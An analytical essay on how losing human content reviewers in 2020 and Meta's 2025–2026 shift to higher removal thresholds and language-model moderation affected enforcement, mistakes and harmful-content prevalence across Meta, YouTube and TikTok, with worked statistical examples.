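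*Covid-related misinformation on YouTube* (2020), a memo from the University of Oxford, identified 8,105 videos with false claims about the virus that spread on social media before YouTube removed them. YouTube took 41 days on average to remove those with known dates. The memo covers October 2019 to June 2020, so the shortage of reviewers explains at most part of the delay. False claims about a new disease are also hard for a classifier to detect because it has no old examples to learn from.

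By September, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Search Engine Journal reports that Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, conceded that while software could find videos that might be harmful, people were better at deciding which ones broke the rules.

### Facebook and Instagram in the same months

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020, but some of its figures moved in the opposite direction to YouTube's. The table combines data from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) with the next quarter's figures from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* by Guy Rosen (2020), then the company's vice president of integrity.

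| Content acted on in 2020 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8 million | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |
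| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

On Instagram, actions against self-injury content fell by almost four fifths and then recovered completely. Actions against child exploitation content fell by half and also recovered. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, attributes the declines to the shortage of reviewers. The company relied heavily on reviewers to judge this material, and their decisions also improved the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies.

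If reviewers miss one harmful image, the software can therefore miss many copies of it. Suppose a reviewer confirms that a new image encourages self-harm, and the software then removes 50 copies. If nobody reviews the image, the original and all 50 copies stay up. The company's count of automatic removals also falls, even though the matching software is working correctly.

Removals may have fallen because users posted less of this material in the spring, rather than because Facebook missed more of it. But it would be quite a coincidence if both kinds of content declined just as the reviewers left and returned to their old levels a few months later. Rosen says the company still prioritised the most harmful posts in these categories, so the missing million or so self-injury removals may have involved milder material. Facebook's prevalence estimates don't show whether harm rose. For self-injury,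 Facebook reported only that fewer than 5 in every 10,000 views were of violating content, and harm could have risen a lot without exceeding that limit.

The recovery also began before all the reviewers were back. From July to September, the company still had reduced capacity but sent its most sensitive content, including suicide and child nudity, to people first. Better routing may have made up for some of the missing reviewers, and better software may also have helped.

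Facebook's own self-injury figures are weaker evidence because most of the decline came before the reviewer shortage or in its first weeks. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* reports that actions fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 in the spring, but the number had been 5 million at the end of 2019. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, the company later revised some of its 2020 figures for self-injury on Facebook as well.

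Removals of child exploitation content are harder to explain, because they halved on Instagram and rose on Facebook. The company did not give a reason for the difference. Perhaps more of Facebook's removals were copies of files already in its database, which software can block without another human review.

Hate speech removals rose sharply despite the loss of reviewers. Rosen credits an expansion of automated detection in English, Spanish, Arabic, Burmese and Indonesian. Because the software improved at the same time as reviewers were lost, the increase may include many more wrongful removals than usual, and the main sign of such mistakes had just disappeared.

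Instagram recorded no appeals from April to June, and Facebook recorded very few, according to EFF. Facebook let users say they disagreed with a decision and reviewed many of these cases, but it could not always offer a full appeal. In the first quarter, users had appealed about 8,100 of Instagram's removals of alleged terrorist content, and the company restored 500 posts after an appeal and 190 without one. In the second quarter, it restored 70 of the more than 380,000 posts it had removed for this reason. It also restored 10 of the roughly 480,000 posts it had removed from Instagram for child nudity or exploitation.

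Reinstatements are not a reliable measure of errors. By that measure, Instagram's moderation would appear to have become nearly perfect, and moderation at YouTube, which assigned extra staff to appeals, would appear to have become much worse. Companies can also find mistakes without appeals. In the same quarter, Facebook restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorist content, or 6 percent of the total, on its own initiative. It may have found a faulty rule and reversed every removal made under it at once.

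The reviewer shortage also kept Facebook from estimating the prevalence of violent content and adult nudity for the quarter, because the company had prioritized removing harmful posts over measuring them. Prevalence was its best measure of how much harmful content it missed, and misses were most likely to increase during the shortage.

### Meta's replacement of reviewers in 2026

The pandemic shortage was sudden and temporary, whereas Meta is now replacing reviewers deliberately. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company is cutting back on outside firms such as Accenture. By June, language models were doing about half of the review work. Its 90 percent target applies only to certain types of content, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). People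 familiar with the plan told the Financial Times that the main aim was to save billions of dollars to help pay for AI. Meta denies this and says the models do the work better.

As evidence, Meta claims that the new systems make, on average, 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations. The average error rate can fall even if it rises for some users. Suppose reviewers misjudge 5 percent of posts in every language. A 13 percent reduction would bring that to 4.35 percent. The AI could reach the same average by misjudging 4 percent of posts in the largest languages, which account for 90 percent of all posts, and 7.5 percent in the others. Speakers of the smaller languages would then see 50 percent more mistakes than before. This would fit the employees' complaint that the systems do particularly badly outside English.

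The total number of mistakes also depends on the number of decisions, and software can judge many more posts than people can. If software made twice as many decisions as people at a 13 percent lower error rate, it would make 74 percent more mistakes.

It is also unclear which model Meta tested. The company had used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. In November, Meta attributed the 13 and 10 percent figures to its "latest tests", but the Financial Times had already reported the same figures in June, so either newer tests gave the same results or the tests were not very recent.

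Meta employees' accounts of staff losses are hard to quantify because two articles based on the same Guardian report conflict. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24, 2026) says that some teams have lost half or two thirds of their staff, while Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have half or two thirds of their staff left. One employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem, then learned that they no longer existed.

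That account suggests that Meta lost other staff as well as reviewers. *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring, a tenth of its workforce, and reassigned another 7,000 employees. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, describes a Reuters investigation into a plan that Mark Zuckerberg later abandoned, to shrink teams across the company by 60 percent. If the people who repaired faulty software or helped wrongly banned users also left, an increase in lasting mistakes would not show that AI is worse than reviewers at judging posts.

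Repro Uncensored, an advocacy group, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a sixfold increase in the monthly average from about 18 to 110. But the group counts only the cases it learns about, and it may have learned about more of them as it became better known. A campaign to report accounts that people disliked could also have caused some of the rise. The figures do not show how many accounts Meta suspended in total, or how many of the 657 bans were wrongful because the account had not broken a rule.

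Some of the suspensions during 2026 were clearly mistakes. In September, Meta restored the Instagram accounts of several LGBTQ+ venues, publications and community figures (Wells, 2026, *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions*). In October, it suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement against Donald Trump, and then apologised (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Metas Willkür unterworfen*). Repro Uncensored counted more than fifty further suspensions of LGBTQ+ accounts in one week of November, according to Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem*. Meta denies any political bias. None of these reports establishes whether a language model, an older classifier or a person made the original decision.

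Meta's published precision does not show a general decline, and it rose on Instagram. This is evidence against a broad collapse in accuracy, but precision for posts can improve while wrongful account bans become more common, and banning an organisation does far more harm than removing one person's photograph.

European figures are just as mixed. Meta had about 7,700 moderators for the EU in March and about 5,900 in its next report, a fall of 23 percent, according to Social Media Today. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose by almost 38 percent, and reports of child sexual exploitation by about 22 percent. On Facebook, reports of child exploitation fell by about 17 percent and reports of bullying by about 30 percent. If the staff cuts were driving these changes, both apps would probably have moved in the same direction, unless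 the cuts affected Instagram much more. Instagram was also gaining users, and reports can increase even if violations don't.

### TikTok's smaller European staff

TikTok has made a deeper cut in Europe. It had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, slightly more than in late 2023, although the number working in English, French and German had already fallen (Kroet 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, a fall of 41 percent (Drecksler 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). Over roughly the same period, its number of EU users grew from 136 million to 189 million, so the number of users per moderator rose from about 21,000 to about 51,000.

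The accuracy that TikTok (2025) reported barely changed at first, going from 99.12 percent in the second half of 2024 to 99.2 percent in the first half of 2025. It fell to 97.6 percent in the next half-year, but TikTok changed what it counts in the same period, so the drop cannot show that the cuts caused a decline. None of these figures covers posts that TikTok missed.

An outside test provides a little evidence about misses. In May 2026, after most of the cuts, the World Jewish Congress checked its collection of antisemitic posts and found that TikTok had removed a far larger share than any other major platform. There was no similar test in 2024, so TikTok may have removed an even larger share then.

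Staff numbers are also only a rough guide to review capacity. TikTok added 64 EU moderators between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, yet removals that involved a person fell by more than a tenth. The moderators may have spent more time on difficult cases, appeals or posts they decided to leave up. The effect of job cuts depends on which moderators leave. A company can lose hundreds without much effect if software handles the posts they judged equally well, but losing a dozen can leave it with no one who understands a particular language, such as Maltese.

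### What reviewers add for each kind of harm

The strongest evidence that reviewers catch harmful content that would otherwise be missed concerns suicide and self-injury. Instagram acted on far less of this content when it lost reviewers, and the amount recovered once it gave the subject priority in the review queue. Instagram's action on child exploitation followed the same pattern. Facebook's did not, which suggests that reviewers matter less where software already recognises most of the files. A person or software must still judge new images correctly the first time.

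With fewer reviewers, software removed more content as hate speech and extremism. In these categories, reviewers mainly prevent wrongful removals. EFF notes that automated systems have difficulty telling terrorist propaganda from footage that documents war crimes, and wrongly removing such footage can destroy evidence. YouTube's figures are consistent with this, although they overstate the effect of losing reviewers because YouTube also had a policy of removing more. Reviewers played the same role for child safety videos on YouTube, where they could distinguish a dangerous challenge from a harmless one.

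If Meta's test results are right, a language model can now make many of the decisions that Instagram lacked the reviewers to make in 2020, including the first judgment on a new image. The 2020 figures therefore probably overstate how many misses the same loss of reviewers would cause today.

Instagram's 70 restorations in the spring of 2020 and the disbanded teams at Meta in 2026 both concern what happens when nobody can correct the software. A more accurate model does not solve this problem for the people it still gets wrong. A company that keeps only a few reviewers would probably do well to assign them to newly found self-harm images, where one judgment can lead to many removals, and to appeals against account bans, where one mistake can make someone lose a business.

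## What happened when Meta demanded more certainty before removal

When platforms lost reviewers in 2020, they had to decide quickly what their software should do without them. In January 2025, Meta chose to change its thresholds and routing to reduce wrongful removals.

Meta's filters had scanned for any breach of its rules until Zuckerberg (2025) announced, in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, that they would focus on illegal content and severe violations. Meta would act on less serious violations only after a user reported them. It would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed a post. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts.

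Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company required more certainty before removing content. Meta audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes. It gave other classifiers additional signals to improve their accuracy, raised thresholds, and required more than one review for some removals. For teenagers, it continued to hide bullying without waiting for a report.

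Meta had good reason to act. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting large spam attacks. FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed the plan, and so did Inserra (2025) in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*. EFF, which had criticised Meta's automation for years, cites a claim in a 2020 document that 77 percent of the posts flagged by software for Arabic terrorist content were false alarms.

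### Fewer mistakes and fewer removals

By its own count, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the fall at more than 75 percent "on a weekly basis" but does not explain the phrase. Later reports instead give precision figures for the whole world.

Removals also fell steeply. Facebook acted on 7.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2024 and 3.4 million a year later. Spam removals halved in a single quarter, from 730 million to 366 million. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) notes that the 3.4 million figure was the lowest since 2018 and that Meta did not explain how it calculated the 50 percent fall in mistakes.

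The number of mistakes depends on both the number of removals and their precision:

mistakes = removals × (1 − precision)

A company that removes half as many posts with the same precision will therefore make half as many wrongful removals, even though each removal is just as likely to be wrong. Suppose a service removes a million posts with 85 percent precision. It could cut every kind of removal by half, or it could switch off one classifier that accounts for 100,000 of those removals and is right only 40 percent of the time.

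| | Removals | Mistakes | Violations removed | Extra misses per mistake avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 850,000 | |
| Half as many removals, same precision | 500,000 | 75,000 | 425,000 | 5.7 |
| Worst classifier switched off | 900,000 | 90,000 | 810,000 | 0.7 |

The first method is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is at least 5.7 times as bad as a miss, while the second is worthwhile even if a wrongful removal is somewhat less bad than a miss. Meta used both kinds of method, and its announcement of a 50 percent fall does not show how much each contributed.

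The larger fall in mistakes is harder to explain by fewer removals alone. If American removals halved while mistakes fell by three quarters, the share of removals that were wrong also halved, for example from 15 to 7.5 percent. Precision improved unless American removals also fell by at least three quarters, and Meta's announcement does not give that figure.

Precision also seems to have improved worldwide. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies 80 to 90 percent, compared with 91 or 92 percent by mid-2026. However, the earlier estimate leaves out large spam attacks, and Meta does not say whether the later ones do. Obvious spam is easy to remove correctly, so including it would raise average precision. Precision probably improved, but perhaps by only a few percentage points.

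### Posts that stopped being violations

Meta narrowed its rules on hateful conduct at the same time, which makes the results much harder to interpret. According to EFF, users may now, among other changes, allege that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and argue for excluding them from teaching or the military on the same grounds. Meta also dropped its ban on comparing people to filth or objects because of characteristics such as their religion. EFF had hoped that less automation would protect users from wrongful removals, but it condemned these changes.

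A post that broke the rules in December could therefore be acceptable in February. If Meta left it up, it no longer counted as a miss, and its views dropped out of the prevalence figure.

Suppose that 100 of every million views are of hateful posts, and the company then permits the posts that get 40 of those views. Reported prevalence falls from 100 to 60 views per million, even though people see the same posts as before. Suppose also that weaker enforcement and bolder users then raise views of the posts that are still banned from 60 to 90 per million, and views of the newly permitted ones from 40 to 80. Users now see 70 percent more posts that counted as hateful under the old rules, but the company reports a 10 percent fall in prevalence.

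Meta told WIRED that the prevalence of hate speech remained stable throughout 2025. That could be true under the new rules even if users saw much more of the content that the old rules banned. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, raises this objection and asks Meta to disclose how its policy changes affect the figures. Meta could do this by labelling the same sample of views under both the old and new rules.

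Defenders of the change would say that the newly permitted posts belong to a legitimate political debate, so leaving them up does no harm that moderation should prevent. A double count would not settle that disagreement, but it would show how many views the disputed posts receive. It would also help explain the fall in hate speech removals, which combines posts Meta now allows, violations it now misses and mistakes it now avoids.

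### Violent content on Facebook

Violent and graphic content is a better test because Meta counts it separately from hateful conduct. Its prevalence on Facebook rose by more than a third in the first quarter after the change. Meta has since published several more figures, each with a different explanation.

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
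| January to March 2025 | About 0.09% | Users shared more of it, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training for reviewers, which affected how they labelled samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | World events |

Prevalence also rose between April and June 2025, and Meta attributed the increase entirely to its efforts to reduce mistakes. That explanation is some of the best evidence that the new thresholds let more harmful content through, because Meta had strong reasons to prefer a different one. The company then took steps to limit the increase, including better guidance on enforcement.

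By the middle of 2026, prevalence was about three times as high as before the change. Much of that increase may have come from the new labelling or from world events, so it can't all be attributed to the thresholds. The latest figure, published in the second half of 2026, may also reflect the AI tools that Meta had begun using to measure prevalence.

Bullying on Facebook rose less, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent in early 2025. Meta attributes the rise to a spike in March. Much bullying now stays up until someone reports it, so the new routing could have worsened the effects of such a spike.

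The early rise in violent content amounts to about 250,000 additional views in every billion. Meta's figures don't show whether the reduction in mistakes was worth this, because Meta counts mistakes in posts and prevalence in views. It also reports the fall in mistakes only as a percentage, and only for the United States.

### Comments aimed at politicians

The Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to measure the effect from outside Meta by analysing nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party. The comments came from the six months before and the six months after the change. Abusive comments tripled against both Republicans and Democrats, according to *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*.

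The group also found that violent threats had quadrupled. But Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports that the total number of comments had also risen, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. The last two columns of the table adjust for this increase.

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
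|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

The share of comments containing threats or hate rose by roughly two thirds, while bullying grew only as fast as the total number of comments. Weaker filters could explain the rise in threats and hate, but the bullying result suggests that much of the additional abuse came from the increase in commenting.

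For a politician, the number of threats matters more than their share of all comments, because four times as many threats are frightening even if harmless comments increase too. Meta is also partly responsible for that number. In the same announcement, Zuckerberg said the company would start recommending political content again, which probably brought politicians more comments of every kind. Raising the threshold for removal was therefore only one of the decisions that could have increased abuse.

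Donald Trump's return to the presidency, which also fell in the period after the change, may have made people angrier. Threats can surge without a new moderation policy. Christopher reports in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* that violent threats and wishes of harm against candidates on X increased fivefold before the November 2026 elections. But X has its own moderation problems and the increase came in a different year, so it cannot show how much Facebook's figures would have risen without the change. Tracking similar comments on several platforms through January 2025 would have been more informative.

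The language models that labelled the Facebook comments were also only about 79 percent accurate. If they wrongly flagged the same share of harmless comments in both periods, those errors would make the rise in the rate of abuse look smaller than it was. The rise could also look larger than it was if the researchers collected all the comments at the same time, because Meta and the commenters would have had longer to delete the older ones.

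A smaller study raises more doubts about how to read the totals. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) report *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025) covers 337,763 comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. Antisemitic comments rose from 6.5 a day to almost 30 after 4 February 2025, but total comments rose eightfold. On those figures, the antisemitic share fell by about 40 percent, although ADL calls it relatively consistent.

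ADL takes the steady share as a sign that Meta was weakening all its moderation, but it seems to be better evidence that people were commenting more. If Meta had only stopped removing antisemitic comments, those comments would have increased faster than harmless ones. The timing also fits ADL's explanation poorly, since the jump came four weeks after Meta's announcement. Meta may have introduced the new filters gradually, but the study's data begin on 1 January and include only six days before the announcement.

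UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) describes a survey of 7,000 users, mostly women and LGBTQ people, by three campaign groups. Seventy-two percent of respondents said they saw more hate against protected groups. The campaign groups had no earlier survey for comparison, and respondents who had heard about the new rules may have been more likely to notice hateful posts.

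The survey does show a harm that Meta's count of mistakes leaves out. About 77 percent of respondents felt less safe expressing themselves freely. A user who stays silent to avoid abuse has lost some freedom of speech, even though Meta has not removed anything.

### Whether user reports filled the gap

In the earlier example of a million posts, a higher threshold did much less damage if reviewers looked at the posts it released. Under Meta's new system, reviewers usually saw a less serious violation only after someone reported it.

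Users filed few additional reports after the change. According to Meta data cited by Ynet, automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, while user reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. Even if every additional report had led to a removal, the increase would have replaced less than 3 percent of the automatic removals that Meta gave up. Some of those removals would have been mistakes, and others concerned posts that Meta now permits, but this is unlikely to account for the whole gap. The effect was still smaller than critics had feared. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* had warned that enforcement could stop in 97 percent of key areas.

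User reporting already appeared to work badly. In a test that ADL published in September 2024, Facebook and Instagram acted on none of the antisemitic content that researchers reported as ordinary users. In a later ADL test, Instagram removed 7 percent of the hateful and extremist content that researchers flagged, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*. ADL chose the material in both tests, so the results may not apply to other reports.

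A human or automated review also does little good if it reaches the wrong decision. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026) concerns a post that accused Jewish people of enabling evil forces and blackmailing politicians. Meta left the post up after an initial review and removed it only when the Oversight Board raised the case. It then conceded that the post broke even the narrower rules. Many of the abusive comments quoted in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's study disappeared shortly before its publication. If Meta removed them, it presumably agreed that they broke its rules.

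Meta might have avoided some of these misses without returning to its old thresholds. By early 2025, it was already using language models to take posts out of review queues when it was highly confident they were harmless, which it says gave reviewers more time for likely violations. Reviewers could have used some of that time to check posts that scored just below the new threshold, without waiting for reports.
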